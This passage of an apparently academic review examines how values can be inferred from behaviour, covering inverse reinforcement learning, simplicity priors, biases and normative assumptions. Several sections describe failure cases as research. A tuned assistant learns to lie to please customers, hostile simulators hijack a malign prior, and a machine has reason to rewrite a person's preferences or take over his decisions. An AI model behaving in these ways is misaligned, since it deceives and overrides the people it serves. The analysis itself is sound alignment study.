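The other study, *Alignment is Localized* (Chaudhury, 2025), looked for the changes that tuning makes inside a model. It compared the basic version of a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B, with a version tuned to follow instructions. For 80 pairs of answers, Chaudhury copied the internal activity of one layer at a time from the tuned model into the basic one and measured how much more strongly the basic model then favoured the answer people had preferred. The effect was concentrated in the middle layers. Copying only the four largest components of one layer's activity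 had about the same effect as copying all of it.

The paper gives inconsistent figures for how much of the layer's variance those four components contain, about 15% in the text but a ratio of 0.986 in the table of results. If the table is right, they contain nearly all of it, and we should expect them to reproduce the effect. Chaudhury acknowledges that the experiment covers one pair of models and a small part of one dataset.

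Even a clean result would describe only the difference between the basic model and the tuned one. The basic model had already learned from ordinary text what politeness and harm are, so tuning may have had little to add. The constitutions produced by Inverse Constitutional AI were short for the same reason.

### Pointing at an elephant

A commenter on the post offered a third line of evidence. Models trained to write bad code may also start giving false medical advice and supporting Hitler. A few directions inside the model, or even one, often control this change. The commenter took this to mean that a model's understanding of morality occupies a very small space.

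Another commenter objected that such a direction only indicates how the model rates something on a scale it has already learned, and doesn't describe goodness itself. A model probably also has only one or a few directions for "elephant", but nobody could explain elephants to an alien by sending it a single 16-bit number. The number could only identify the concept to a receiver that already has it.

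We can put the objection in terms of a two-part code. If a reward function is a weighted sum of features, its length is

L(R) = L(features) + L(weights).

A common approximation is ½ log₂ n bits per weight, where n is the number of observations. With 10,000 recorded choices, ten weights take about 66 bits and a thousand take about 6,600. The number of dimensions affects this second term but is a poor guide to the first. Joan's friend is one dimension of her lunches in any vocabulary, but stating that dimension took nine times as many bits in the vocabulary that had no word for it.

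The first commenter accepted that the concept of goodness must be spread through the model's weights, but pointed out that the weights still limit its size. A model with eight billion weights at 8 bits each fits into 8 gigabytes, and the weights also encode much besides goodness. But 8 gigabytes is 64 billion bits, and nobody has measured what share of them concerns morality. An observer who had to learn all 64 billion bits from Joan's choices, at half a bit per choice, would need more than a hundred billion choices.

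An observer that already has the model doesn't have to learn the definitions from Joan, because the model learned them from text. Her choices only have to supply the weights. This seems to be the best argument for treating values as compact in practice, and the elephant objection doesn't defeat it. The drawback is that the weights then refer to the model's concepts. If Joan's idea of generosity differs from the one the model learned, a short description will describe the wrong idea, and correcting it will take extra bits and evidence.

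### What the genome limits

Another argument for compactness is that the genome is small, so whatever generates human values and can't be learned from the environment is no more complex than tens or hundreds of fuzzy face detectors. A commenter on *The big picture of alignment talk part 1* summarised the argument this way and asked whether it contradicts the common view that human values are highly complex.

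It need not, because the genome limits only what is inborn. The human genome has about three billion base pairs, or six billion bits at two bits each, and most of them have nothing to do with motives. But the values that a person ends up with also depend on what happens to her. In terms of description length,

K(learned values) ≤ K(inborn rewards and learning rules) + K(experience) + c.

A small genome keeps the first term small, but the second term covers a lifetime. Suppose Joan was born with a wish for other people's approval. That wish could lead her to think it stingy or sensible to order the cheapest dish in front of a friend, depending on where she grew up.

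A commenter on the post about bottlenecks made this objection and compared the brain to an AI system, which can learn complicated values from complicated training data even when its training rule is simple. The commenter also doubted that the genetic bottleneck is needed to explain any simplicity in our values, since every effective learning algorithm has to favour simple solutions. The commenter guessed that human values are not especially simple, but are small enough to leave room in the brain for other things.

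There is an exception if the description may use unlimited computation. Simple physical laws presumably produced both Joan's inborn rewards and everything that happened to her, so a program that simulated the universe and then pointed to Joan might be quite short, though no real observer could run it. Anyone who relies on the genome argument therefore has to say how much computation the description may use, as Kosoy's critics found with her measure of goal-directedness.

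*Computational anatomy of human values* (2023) proposes that human values are mainly linguistic concepts, which the cortex learns largely from language, and that these concepts influence behaviour through links to simple reward signals. The author calls the account speculative and expects many of its details to be wrong. If it is broadly right, people who share a language also share most of the description of their values. A system that had learned that language would already have the shared part, so the rest of one person's description could be fairly short.

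### Values that follow from other values

A long list of values can have a short description if most of the list follows from a few entries. The philosopher Paul de Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, argues that human values have this structure. He starts from the *value generalisation problem*, his term for the fact that people care about far more outcomes than they ever have a chance to act on. For example, he would hate to find a scorpion in his bedroom, but nobody could have learned this from his behaviour, because he has never had to run away from one.

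People solve such problems easily. De Font-Reaulx has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin, but he is confident that the cousin doesn't want a scorpion in his bedroom either. The cousin presumably values his health, and a scorpion would threaten it. De Font-Reaulx contrasts this with the kind of statistical prediction Spotify uses to recommend music. That method needs many similar cases, so it helps little with highly personal situations and not at all with catastrophes that have never happened.

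In his model, an outcome o can have some value for its own sake, r(o), and can also inherit value from the outcomes x₁ to xₙ that it makes more or less likely:

V(o) = r(o) + Σᵢ Impact(o, xᵢ).

The impact on a single outcome x is the expected value with o minus the expected value without it, which simplifies to

Impact(o, x) = [V(x) − V(not x)] · [P(x | o) − P(x | not o)].

The probabilities are the person's own beliefs about what causes what. His example is Miriam, who gets vaccinated against flu. To use invented numbers, suppose she values avoiding flu at 10 and catching it at 0, and believes the vaccine raises her chance of avoiding it from 85% to 95%. Being vaccinated is then worth 10 × 0.1 = 1 to her. If she believed she was already immune, she would expect the vaccine to make no difference to her chances, so it would be worth nothing to her.

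The inference also works backwards. Someone who sees Miriam get a flu vaccine can infer that she wants to avoid flu, and then predict her attitude to other things that prevent or spread it.

This structure could save many bits. Suppose Miriam has values for 1,000 outcomes, each on a scale with 32 levels. Listing them separately takes 5,000 bits. If only 20 of the outcomes matter to her for their own sake, it takes 138 bits to identify those 20 and another 100 to give their values. Her values for the other 980 follow from her beliefs about causes. The description has to include those beliefs too, but an observer that already understands how flu spreads has to record only where Miriam's beliefs differ from its own.

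De Font-Reaulx gives examples and a formula but no simulation or experiment, so we don't know how much shorter the description would be for real people. That depends on how many things people value for their own sake. He lists fast cars, freedom of speech, the survival of tigers and a goal for Liverpool, which seem to have nothing in common, and the paper doesn't derive them from anything more basic. He also cites neuroscience for the claim that the brain computes expected values in a common currency. That would explain how people trade one thing off against another, but the list of things they value could still be very long.

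The scorpion is also an easy case, because nearly everyone shares the values that explain the reaction. Joan's lunches are harder. She may enjoy a good meal in company for its own sake, in which case V(o) comes from r(o), or she may order it to keep her friend's good opinion, in which case the same V(o) comes from one of the impacts.

False beliefs raise another problem, which de Font-Reaulx leaves open. Someone may value smoking only because he thinks it is harmless. A short description that derives this value from his belief would predict his behaviour correctly, but an AI couldn't determine from it whether to help him smoke.

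### Is a utility function the right form?

De Font-Reaulx thinks researchers have overlooked this structure because they represent values as utility functions. A utility function can show that Miriam values both being vaccinated and being free of flu, but not that she values the first because of the second. An inverse reinforcement learning program applied to her behavior might infer that she finds being vaccinated rewarding in itself, and would then have no basis for predicting that she will avoid a colleague who has the flu.

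Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that a reward function that adds up scores step by step can't easily represent the wish to keep a promise, because whether an action keeps a promise depends on what the person said earlier. Utility functions over whole histories can represent this wish, but they also include the degenerate one that rewards exactly what the person did.

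Both kinds of function also assume that, given any two options, a person either prefers one or regards them as equally good. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of someone choosing between a democratic country, where she risks severe poverty, and a rich country without political freedom. She may prefer neither and yet not see them as equal. If they were exactly equal, a slightly higher salary in the rich country would be enough to make her prefer it, and for many people it wouldn't be. They cite empirical studies that found such gaps in people's preferences, and conclude that a utility function can only approximate those preferences.

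A compression method can describe a person's values as a complete ranking, or in a longer format that allows gaps, where she ranks neither of two options above the other. A complete ranking of ten options takes 22 bits. One way to allow for gaps is to use two rankings, say one for freedom and one for security, and to count an option as better only if it comes higher in both. That takes 44 bits, so the method will select the single ranking unless the record contains enough choices that this ranking predicts badly. Until then, the method treats the gaps as random error around a single ranking. An AI that acted on that ranking would settle questions that the person had left open.

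Zhi-Xuan and colleagues concede that reward and utility functions are useful partly because they are compact. A full list of someone's comparisons between possible histories of the universe could accommodate gaps in the person's preferences, but it would be enormous and give little guidance in a new situation. They therefore want alternatives to these functions to be compact too.

Their own proposal divides a decision into three stages. In the first, a separate procedure for each of the person's values, such as honesty or beauty, evaluates the options. The second weighs these judgements against each other as far as the situation allows, and may leave some options unranked. The third picks an action. The evaluations can be complicated. Judging whether an action was helpful, for instance, requires working out what the other person was trying to do and whether the action furthered it. A utility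 function might include helpfulness as a single feature with a single weight, but most of the description would lie in the procedure for evaluating it.

The three stages fit human deliberation better than a single score does, but they make the inference harder because the friend's influence on Joan's lunches could occur at any stage.

A more radical objection is that people are loose bundles of evolved and learned habits, so describing a person as a utility maximiser takes more bits than describing the habits. The difference can't be large, because Armstrong and Mindermann's greedy pair turns any set of habits into a reward function for a few extra bits. A stronger version of the objection is that a utility function would save no bits. It saves bits only when many habits serve the same end. Martin's races, his new shoes and the evenings he keeps free are shorter to describe as one wish to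 run than as three separate habits. But if he also taps the door frame on his way out, adding a love of door frames to his utility function would explain nothing beyond the tapping.

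## How can a short, well-fitting description misstate what someone cares about?

A short description of a person can fit the record well and still leave out one of her values, give her the wrong motive or count a bias as something she wants. These errors would remain even if we could exclude every degenerate pair and every reversed sign, and they are harder to notice because the description looks sensible. More data corrects only some of them, however much we collect.

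### Rare values that matter a great deal

Code length depends on how often a value affects a choice, not on how much the person cares about it. Suppose the record covers 1,000 of Joan's replies to customers' emails. The rule "Send the reply that pleases the customer most" accounts for nearly all of them. Twice, the most pleasing reply would have been a lie, and both times Joan told the truth and lost the sale.

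The description already allows for slips at a rate of one reply in 128, so each unexplained reply takes log₂ 128 = 7 bits to record. Treating both refusals as slips takes 14 bits. A clause saying that Joan doesn't lie would account for them. Suppose that clause takes 30 bits to state. Adding it would make the total 16 bits longer, so the shortest description leaves out her honesty.

Five refusals would be enough to keep the clause, because recording them as slips would take 35 bits. Five instances would also be enough to keep any other clause of that length, however trivial. If Joan had left out exclamation marks five times when customers would have liked them, the description would include her dislike of exclamation marks and omit her honesty, even if she would resign rather than lie.

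A machine could keep the longer description as a possibility instead of discarding it. Under a simplicity prior, the version with the honesty clause is about 65,000 (2^16) times less probable than the one without it. A machine that weighed each possibility by its probability and what was at stake would therefore refuse to lie only if it treated a lie as at least 65,000 times as bad as a lost sale.

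The omission does most damage when a system optimises the shortened values. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) analyses a similar problem in language models that developers tune to score well on a learned reward r. If the model gave answer z a probability of π₀(z) before tuning, its probability afterwards is proportional to

π₀(z) · exp(r(z)/λ),

where a smaller λ means stronger optimisation. The paper treats r as a mixture of what people really find acceptable and a spurious feature that happened to go with it. It includes an example in which tuning makes the answers less acceptable, even though r looked predictive in training.

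The same formula applies if an AI system drafts Joan's email replies. Suppose one draft in 500 contains a lie before tuning, and a reply with a lie pleases the customer one unit more than an honest one. After tuning, about 0.5% of replies contain a lie if λ = 1, and about 98% do if λ = 0.1. Honesty affected only 2 of Joan's 1,000 replies because she rarely had a tempting lie available, but a system that searches for the most pleasing reply will find one almost every time.

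Observing more of Joan's behaviour would eventually correct the description. At two refusals per 1,000 replies, the fifth refusal should come after about 2,500 replies. Looking at three more occasions on which Joan could profit from lying would be quicker. A different description language could also help, because a clause that took fewer than 14 bits would stay in the description without any new observations.

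Even then, the description might give honesty too little weight. Suppose Joan is modeled as a Boltzmann-rational planner choosing between a lie and an honest reply that are otherwise equally attractive. With a weight of 5 on honesty, she tells the truth 99.3% of the time, and with a weight of 50 she practically always does. Over five refusals to lie, the larger weight saves only about 0.05 bits, so if larger weights take more bits to encode, the shortest description will use the smaller one. To learn how much honesty matters to her, an observer has to see what she turns down when lying would benefit her much more.

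### Charity or status

A description can also replace a person's real motive with a simpler one. In an appendix to his reply to Armstrong and Mindermann, Kokotajlo imagines someone who gives little to charity, and does so conspicuously and ineffectively. One account is that this donor wants to help the poor, and a series of excuses explains why he doesn't do it better. Another is that he wants other people, and himself, to believe that he wants to help the poor. Kokotajlo supposes that both accounts fit equally well but that the second is much simpler.

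Suppose wanting to help takes 20 bits to state and each of the three excuses takes 15, for a total of 65 bits, while wanting to seem charitable takes 40. A simplicity prior then makes the second account 2^25, or about 34 million, times more probable than the first.

On one reading, the shorter account is right. We often distrust people who need a new excuse for every failure, and the length of the donor's excuses is evidence that he doesn't care. On the other reading, the excuses describe real weaknesses. He means to give more but spends the money first, he enjoys being thanked, and he never gets round to finding out which charities do any good. Plenty of people who care about the poor behave like this, and a method that always chose the shorter account would misjudge them. Kokotajlo doesn't regard the case as a counterexample to using simplicity, though he says he could be persuaded that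 it is.

What a helpful machine should do depends on the donor's motive. It could set up a monthly payment to an effective charity if he wants to help, or get his name on a plaque if he wants to seem charitable.

A record of the rest of his life might reverse the ranking. Suppose he also pays his bills late and buys whatever phone the shop recommends. Any description of him then has to include that he puts things off and doesn't do research, whatever his motive for giving. Two of the three excuses therefore add no further length, so wanting to help adds 35 bits, while wanting to seem charitable still adds 40. The 5-bit difference makes wanting to help 32 times more probable than wanting to seem charitable.

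New situations could help too. Someone could offer him a private payroll deduction that starts next year. He has a good reason to accept if he wants to help but lacks willpower, but little reason if he only cares about his reputation. The test isn't decisive, because the deduction might still help him think well of himself. He could then be offered evidence about whether his charity achieves anything, which he might prefer not to see if he only wants to feel generous. He might also avoid the evidence because he cares and fears bad news, but each further excuse lengthens the account in which he cares.

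He may well have both motives. Stating both takes 60 bits before any excuses, so a short record will tend to support only one. A prior based on how common vanity and weak will are would be more useful here than one based on length, but building it would require studying people.

### Biases recorded as values

A method that fixes the planner in advance can't represent a bias the planner lacks, so it puts the bias into the reward function. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, describe a person who gets a reward of −1 for buying a gym membership, −16 for exercising, 30 for enjoying the benefits and 0 for going home. She discounts hyperbolically, so a reward t steps away is multiplied by 1/(1 + t). Before she buys the membership, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, which is better than going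 home. Once she has bought it, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so she would rather go home.

If she doesn't foresee this change, she buys a membership and never uses it. Most IRL methods assume *exponential* discounting, in which each step of delay shrinks a reward by the same factor. An optimal planner that discounts this way never reverses its plans merely because time has passed. To explain her behaviour under this assumption, with going home still worth 0, IRL has to assign a value of at least 0 to buying the membership in itself. A machine that acted on this value would have no reason not to buy her another membership that she won't use. Skalse and Abate show that, for people who don't discount exponentially, IRL generally can't learn enough about the reward function to identify the right policy.

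How wrong can the assumed planner be before the inferred values are wrong too? Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked this out for the standard planners. Suppose the learner assumes planner f, but the person's actual planner is g and her true reward function is R*. With unlimited data, the learner settles on some reward function R_h for which

f(R_h) = g(R*).

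The error is harmless if R_h agrees with R*. Agreement can mean that both have the same best policies or, more strictly, that both rank all policies in the same order. The stricter test matters when a machine can't carry out the best policy and has to choose among the others.

| Assumed planner | Errors that preserve the best policies | Errors that preserve the whole ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann-rational | Any, if the person takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often | Only a wrong noise level |
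| Maximum-entropy | Some, but with no simple description | Only a wrong noise level |
| Optimal | None | None |
| Any of these, with a wrong discount factor or a wrong model of what actions lead to | None guaranteed | None guaranteed |

The result for the Boltzmann-rational planner suggests that IRL can tolerate random mistakes. If Joan misreads the price board on one day in ten, she still usually gets the dish she wants, so IRL can still identify her best policy. But this works only if, in every situation, the person usually takes the best action. Martin runs only when his phone reminds him to. If he also wants to run on evenings without a reminder, he never takes the best action on those evenings, and IRL will record his forgetfulness as a preference for staying in.

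The last row of the table is more worrying, because nobody knows a person's discount factor exactly. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, found no guarantee that a slightly wrong factor leads to only slightly wrong policies, although they had expected this in 2022. They measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale where 0 means that both rank all policies in the same order, 1 that they rank them in opposite orders, and about 0.5 that the rankings are unrelated. As long as the person's actions have some effect on what happens next, they could not guarantee a distance below 0.5, however small the error in the discount factor. The same holds for errors about what her actions lead to.

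Suppose the observer thinks that a reward tomorrow is worth 0.91 times as much to the person as one today, and the true figure is 0.90. The observer could add 1,000 points for entering some state and subtract 1,098.9 points the next day. Because 0.91 × 1,098.9 = 1,000, the two changes cancel and the predicted behaviour stays the same, so no record of behaviour can rule them out. But at the true figure, the subtraction is worth only 989 points today, so entering the state is worth 11 points more than it should be. If the things the person really cares about differ by only a point or two, those 11 points will outweigh the differences.

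Compression should help here, because stating two large numbers that cancel takes bits and saves none. Skalse and Abate also argue that if the true reward function is probably simple and the learner looks for a simple one, the inferred values will probably be close to the true ones, as long as the error in the assumed planner does little harm *among simple reward functions*. Whether this condition holds depends on what counts as simple. In the 2022 paper, they note that a wrong discount factor does no harm if the reward function rewards only a single transition, but that is because the discount factor then doesn't affect which policies are best.

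The 2024 paper also proves that tiny errors in the observed policy can reverse the inferred values under any planner that varies smoothly with the reward function, including the Boltzmann-rational and maximum-entropy planners. If Joan chooses soup over pasta 50.1% of the time and the observer estimates 49.9%, the observer gets her preference backwards. That mistake would hardly matter if she barely cares which she eats, but the measure of distance doesn't account for how strongly she cares.

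These are all worst-case results, in which one pair of reward functions is enough to break a guarantee, so they don't show that IRL usually fails. There is some experimental evidence on more typical cases. A 2021 study by Chan and colleagues, cited in Skalse and Abate's *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), found that a wrong planner can lead to large errors in the inferred reward and that a more accurate one reduces them. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) also describes the inference as potentially very brittle when the planner is wrong, including in tasks with continuous movement.

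*Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on how people travel, warns that if a model leaves out relevant facts about a traveller's situation, the learned reward can also absorb her beliefs and constraints. A driver who avoids a bridge because her lorry is too heavy for it will seem to dislike the bridge. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that earlier models of human error assumed a fixed policy, and extends the inference to people who are still learning. Someone new to the canteen might order fish for a fortnight because she hasn't tried the pasta yet, and a model that assumed a fixed policy would treat those orders as evidence that she prefers fish.

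Observing more behaviour of the same kind doesn't correct these errors. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that when the assumed planner is wrong, the reward it implies is still well defined but may not be the person's own. More data then gives a more precise estimate of the wrong reward.

Varied situations are more useful, because a reward function that has absorbed a bias will often predict badly in other situations. If the gym customer really liked owning memberships, she would accept one as a gift and renew it every year. But people often infer preferences because they have no record of the situation they want to predict. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes how economists inferred the preferences of Danish car owners under one of the world's highest taxes on new cars and used them to predict what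 a lower tax would do. Denmark had changed the tax too little for earlier data to show the effect of a lower tax or to check the prediction.

A different prior over reward functions wouldn't remove the error, because the error comes from the planner. A prior that also lets the planner vary could remove it, but then we would again have to rely on simplicity to separate biases from values.

### Two languages, two answers

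The choice of language can decide which values a description contains. Suppose Rosa allocates weekend shifts to her team, and she may care either that everyone gets an equal share or that the longest-serving staff choose first. Language A has a word for equal shares but none for seniority, so the first account takes 10 bits and the second, which has to include a definition of seniority, takes 50. Language B reverses these figures. Recording the exceptions takes 0.3 bits per decision under equal shares and 0.5 bits under seniority.

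| Account and length of record | Language A | Language B |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares, 100 decisions | 10 + 30 = 40 bits | 50 + 30 = 80 bits |
| Seniority, 100 decisions | 50 + 50 = 100 bits | 10 + 50 = 60 bits |
| Equal shares, 300 decisions | 10 + 90 = 100 bits | 50 + 90 = 140 bits |
| Seniority, 300 decisions | 50 + 150 = 200 bits | 10 + 150 = 160 bits |

After 100 decisions, an observer using language A would conclude that Rosa cares about equality, while one using language B would conclude that she cares about seniority. The equal-shares rule saves 0.2 bits per decision, so it makes up its 40-bit disadvantage in language B after 200 decisions. After that, both observers would conclude that she cares about equality.

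More data wouldn't help if the longest-serving staff always happened to be the ones owed a shift, because both accounts would predict the same decisions and the 40-bit gap in each language would remain. A new situation could close the gap. If a recent recruit is owed a shift and Rosa gives it to him, that decision counts as a slip under the seniority account. At 7 bits per slip, six such decisions would outweigh the 40 bits.

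Neither remedy can settle whether Rosa wants equal shares or would rather favour her friends but can never bring herself to. Both accounts fit her behaviour in every possible situation, so if the two languages rank the accounts differently, observing more of her behaviour won't change that.

One could merge the two vocabularies. With 64 words instead of 32, each word takes 6 bits, so "equal shares" and "seniority" each take 12 bits, including the word "stop". The record then favours equal shares from early on. But whoever compiles the vocabulary still decides which values get a word, and merging doesn't help a value that has no word in either language. Comparing languages is probably more useful as a warning. If two reasonable languages lead to different values for Rosa, the record hasn't settled what she values.

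### Programs with hostile authors

If the description can be any program, the shortest one might not describe the person in any recognisable way. Kokotajlo gives an example adapted from an older argument that a simplicity prior over all programs is "malign". One possible program simulates a universe with simple laws, where intelligent beings evolve and acquire enormous computing power. They simulate other universes, including ours, and write down Joan's policy in huge flaming letters. The program runs the simple universe until it finds the letters, then reads them out, and so generates everything Joan does.

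This program could be very short. Suppose the laws take 1,000 bits and the instructions for finding the letters take 500, while a direct description of Joan's policy takes a million. The program is then 998,500 bits shorter than the direct description.

The beings would have a motive, because if a powerful machine in our universe acts on the shortest program that fits its data, whoever controls that program's output can influence the machine. They could copy Joan's behaviour throughout the record, then change the output when the machine is about to make an important decision. If the machine already knew her whole policy, they couldn't change the policy, but they could still choose a planner and a reward function that together produce it.

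A competing program could simulate our own universe and point to the real Joan. Our universe's laws may be just as simple, so the argument depends on whether the flaming letters are easier to find than she is. Picking out one of the roughly 100 billion people who have ever lived takes about 37 bits, and the program also has to locate the Earth and work out a policy from a human body. Beings who want to be found could put their message somewhere that takes very few bits to specify. But they would have to guess whose behaviour the machine was trying to compress, and if they wrote down many people's policies to be safe, the program would need extra bits to pick out Joan's. Nobody knows which of these effects is larger.

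Kokotajlo suggests that a prior that counts computing time might exclude such programs, because simulating a universe is extremely slow. He isn't confident that it would work, and a commenter on his post didn't feel much better about this kind of prior than about the original. The result depends heavily on how the prior counts time. Under the measure Kt, which adds the logarithm of the running time, a simulation of 2^400 steps adds only 400 bits, bringing the total to 1,900, still far below a million. Under KT, which adds the running time itself, the same simulation adds 2^400 bits, which excludes it.

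But KT would also penalise ordinary thought. If a chess player calculates for ten billion steps before every move, KT adds at least ten billion bits for that calculation, whereas a table of the 4,000 moves she has made so far might take 20,000 bits and hardly any time to read. KT would therefore rank the table higher, even though it leaves out that she wants to win. Kt adds only about 45 bits for all 4,000 searches, but its penalty is also too small to exclude the simulated universe. A useful prior would need to penalise computation enough to exclude the simulation without making deliberation look improbable, and Kokotajlo's suggestion doesn't include a way to set that penalty.

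Observing more behaviour or more varied situations can't expose a hostile program that copies the record correctly, since its authors can wait for a case that suits them before making it deviate. Restricting the format does exclude such a program, because a ranking of soup, pasta and fish or a list of weights on road types can't contain a simulated universe. The worry applies to the ideal of searching every possible program, which no computer can carry out, and it is a reason not to treat that ideal as the standard that practical methods should approximate.

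## What has to be known besides behaviour and simplicity?

To infer values from behaviour, we need at least one assumption about what counts as a value and what counts as a mistake. This assumption can be short. In one set of simulations, a program recovered most of what an agent wanted with one extra assumption, and almost none of it without.

Any reward function fits any policy, so we can't learn a normative assumption by watching the person. The forum post *Normative assumptions* defines these as assumptions that distinguish between planner-reward pairs that produce the same policy. Armstrong and Mindermann describe them as beliefs about which reward functions are more likely and about what roughly rational behaviour looks like. They infer that we all hold some, because people so often agree about each other's mistakes.

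Those shared assumptions may not be inborn. Children could learn them from the thousands of remarks they hear, such as "he didn't mean to". But a child who learns this way is already assuming that the remarks are true.

Martin runs only when his phone reminds him to, and general assumptions rule out some explanations of this but not all. Assuming that he wants something rules out the indifferent pair, assuming that he sometimes fails to get it rules out the greedy pair, and assuming that he doesn't always choose what he likes least rules out the anti-greedy pair. He may still want to run and forget, or want to stay in and be unable to resist his phone. Both accounts fit the assumptions, because in each he wants something and gets it on only some evenings. To choose between them, we need an assumption about reminders, such as that they help people do what they already want to do. That is true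 of most reminders, but we can't learn it from the record of Martin's evenings.

### Taking people at their word

We could ask Martin why he stays in. In the discussion of Kokotajlo's reply to Armstrong and Mindermann, one commenter argued that they had proved the wrong theorem. The commenter held that an account of a person has to fit everything we observe, including statements such as "if I were more rational, I would be exercising now instead of watching TV". The greedy pair, under which Martin never makes a mistake, seems to contradict such a statement.

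However, speaking is also behaviour. Martin's policy specifies what he says as well as whether he runs, so the indifferent planner produces the sentence along with everything else he does. The greedy pair can give him a point for saying it. Armstrong similarly replied that a statement is an act, and that we would still have to decide whether it is true. Martin's words count against the degenerate pairs only if we assume that they report what he wants.

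Martin's words affect description length, but they don't solve the problem. Suppose he talks about his wishes 40 times a year, and each remark takes 20 bits to list. If he wants to run and says what he wants, we can derive about half of each remark from those two facts, which saves 400 bits. But the degenerate pairs can contain this honest account and save the same amount. An account on which Martin hates running and says whatever makes him sound healthy can too, because it predicts the same remarks. Only accounts that treat his remarks as unrelated to one another miss the saving.

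To read the remarks as reports, we have to assume that we understand his words, that he is sincere and that he knows what he wants. The last assumption is probably the least safe. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research showing that people are partly blind to their own biases, so someone who sincerely denies a bias may still have it.

A narrower assumption is that people are usually right when they say they regret something. A companion post about regret, also called *Normative assumptions*, argues that this assumption helps to infer people's values when combined with a simplicity prior. If Martin regrets the evenings he stays in and never the evenings he runs, anyone who claims that he hates running has to treat all of these regrets as mistaken.

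This assumption does not always hold, because people also express regret to be polite or to please a doctor. The post points out that once the assumption holds only "depending on the context", the simplicity prior no longer helps much unless we also have a complicated description of when the assumption applies.

Suppose one expression of regret makes it nine times as likely that Martin wanted to run as that he didn't. Ten independent statements like this would favour his wanting to run by 9^10, or about 3.5 billion, to one. But if he made all ten to his doctor, and he tells his doctor the same thing every time whether or not he means it, they may be no stronger evidence than a single statement.

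The post suggests asking people about regret, for example whether the regret they express to doctors is usually genuine. That would give a more detailed picture, if we assume their answers are correct. The post also warns that relying on regret alone could produce a machine that simply minimises regret, which it could do by persuading Martin that exercise is pointless.

### Looking inside the person

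We could also look at how a person's mind produces the behaviour. Armstrong calls knowledge of an agent's full policy *black-box* knowledge. *White-box* knowledge also includes the agent's internal parts and how they connect. *Structured white-box* knowledge adds labels that identify some parts as beliefs and others as preferences. One commenter compared white-box knowledge without labels to reading a program's source code with every name replaced by a random string.

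In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann offer Alice's two poker programs as one possible approach to finding normative assumptions. The programs' labels matter a great deal, because if they were random strings, each program would only compare some number with a half, and nothing would show that the number is her chance of winning. In a human brain, we would have to work out what patterns of neural activity refer to, which philosophers call the *symbol grounding* problem.

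In his 2019 research agenda, Armstrong tries to build a utility function from this kind of knowledge. He starts from *partial preferences*, the comparisons a person makes in her mental models between two situations that differ in one respect, such as "I wish I were rich rather than poor." He makes the normative assumption that these comparisons are her preferences, and acknowledges that this is a choice nothing in the world compels us to make.

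The agenda then proposes roughly the following steps:

1. Collect the person's partial preferences, including those she would form if someone asked her a short question that didn't steer her.
2. Work out what they refer to by finding internal variables that predict things in the outside world.
3. Separate preferences about the world from preferences about what kind of person to be, and both from *meta-preferences*, which are preferences about her own preferences.
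4. Weight each preference by its strength, with less weight for those about extreme situations.
5. Combine them into one utility function.

*Some comments on Stuart Armstrong's research agenda v0.9* describes the combination as working from the top level down and updating the procedure after each level. For instance, if Martin wants to be someone who exercises, that meta-preference adds weight to his wish to run and takes some away from his liking for the sofa.

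This would exclude accounts that match Martin's behaviour but not his thinking. If he imagines an evening run and an evening on the sofa and rates the run higher, he wants to run, whatever he then does. But an observer has to know which internal signal means "higher". An observer who read it backwards would infer the opposite of his values, so the sign problem remains unless the signals are labelled correctly.

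Commenters on the agenda raised two further problems. One commenter values the existence of positive conscious experiences but can't tell whether an arbitrary physical system has any, and doubted that standard machine learning could extend the preference to such systems. Armstrong agreed that it can't yet, and treated the problem as one of symbol grounding. The other commenter pointed out that once we have chosen a procedure and a model of the person, there are no further "actual preferences" against which a machine could check the result. Armstrong's main safeguard is to include very general preferences, such as a strong one against killing everyone, which should make disastrous results less likely.

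The agenda also takes a person's preferences at a particular time, because a machine could otherwise change them into ones that are easier to satisfy. In another appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann explain why it isn't enough to treat such changed preferences as *unlikely* to be the person's real ones. Suppose a machine could leave Martin alone or make him want nothing except to press a button all day. It gives a 99% probability to his original values being the ones that count and 1% to the new ones. Leaving him alone is worth 10 points by his original values. Changing him is worth 5 points by his original values and 1,000 by the new ones. The expected value of changing him is then

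0.99 × 5 + 0.01 × 1,000 = 14.95,

so the machine would change him. (The numbers are invented.)

Even a machine that was certain of Martin's original values could have a reason to interfere. He doesn't pursue those values perfectly, so the machine could fulfil them better if it took over his decisions. Armstrong and Mindermann note that their formalism doesn't yet capture mental integrity or self-determination. Someone would have to add these as further assumptions.

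### Supplying a list of biases

If we already know some of the ways people go wrong, we can include them among the possible planners. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) describes an early experiment of this kind, in which the program allowed for two departures from rationality. An agent might have false beliefs, such as thinking that a closed restaurant is open. It might also discount hyperbolically, like the person with the unused gym membership, and so abandon its plans when a tempting option gets close. A *naive* agent doesn't foresee this change of mind, while a *sophisticated* agent does and plans around it.

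A small grid of streets has a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two branches of a doughnut shop. One walker sets off towards the café by the shortest route but stops at a doughnut shop on the way, although the other branch was closer to the start. Another takes a longer route to the café that avoids the doughnut shop.

In a simplified version of the first walk, with invented numbers, a doughnut is worth 10, a meal at the café is worth c, and the walker divides the value of anything d steps away by 1 + d. At the start, the nearer doughnut shop is 3 steps away and the café is 6. She heads for the café, so c/7 is more than 10/4, and c is more than 17.5. Later she is 1 step from the other doughnut shop and 3 steps from the café. She now chooses the doughnut, so 10/2 is more than c/4, and c is less than 20. Her walk therefore shows that she values the café meal between 1.75 and 2 times as much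 as the doughnut.

Evans and colleagues did this with Bayes's rule. Their program calculated how probable the observed walk was under different combinations of utilities, beliefs, discount rate, amount of random error and type of agent. This allowed for more than one explanation. If the noodle shop was closed, for example, the second walker might have been avoiding temptation, or might have wanted noodles and not known the shop was closed.

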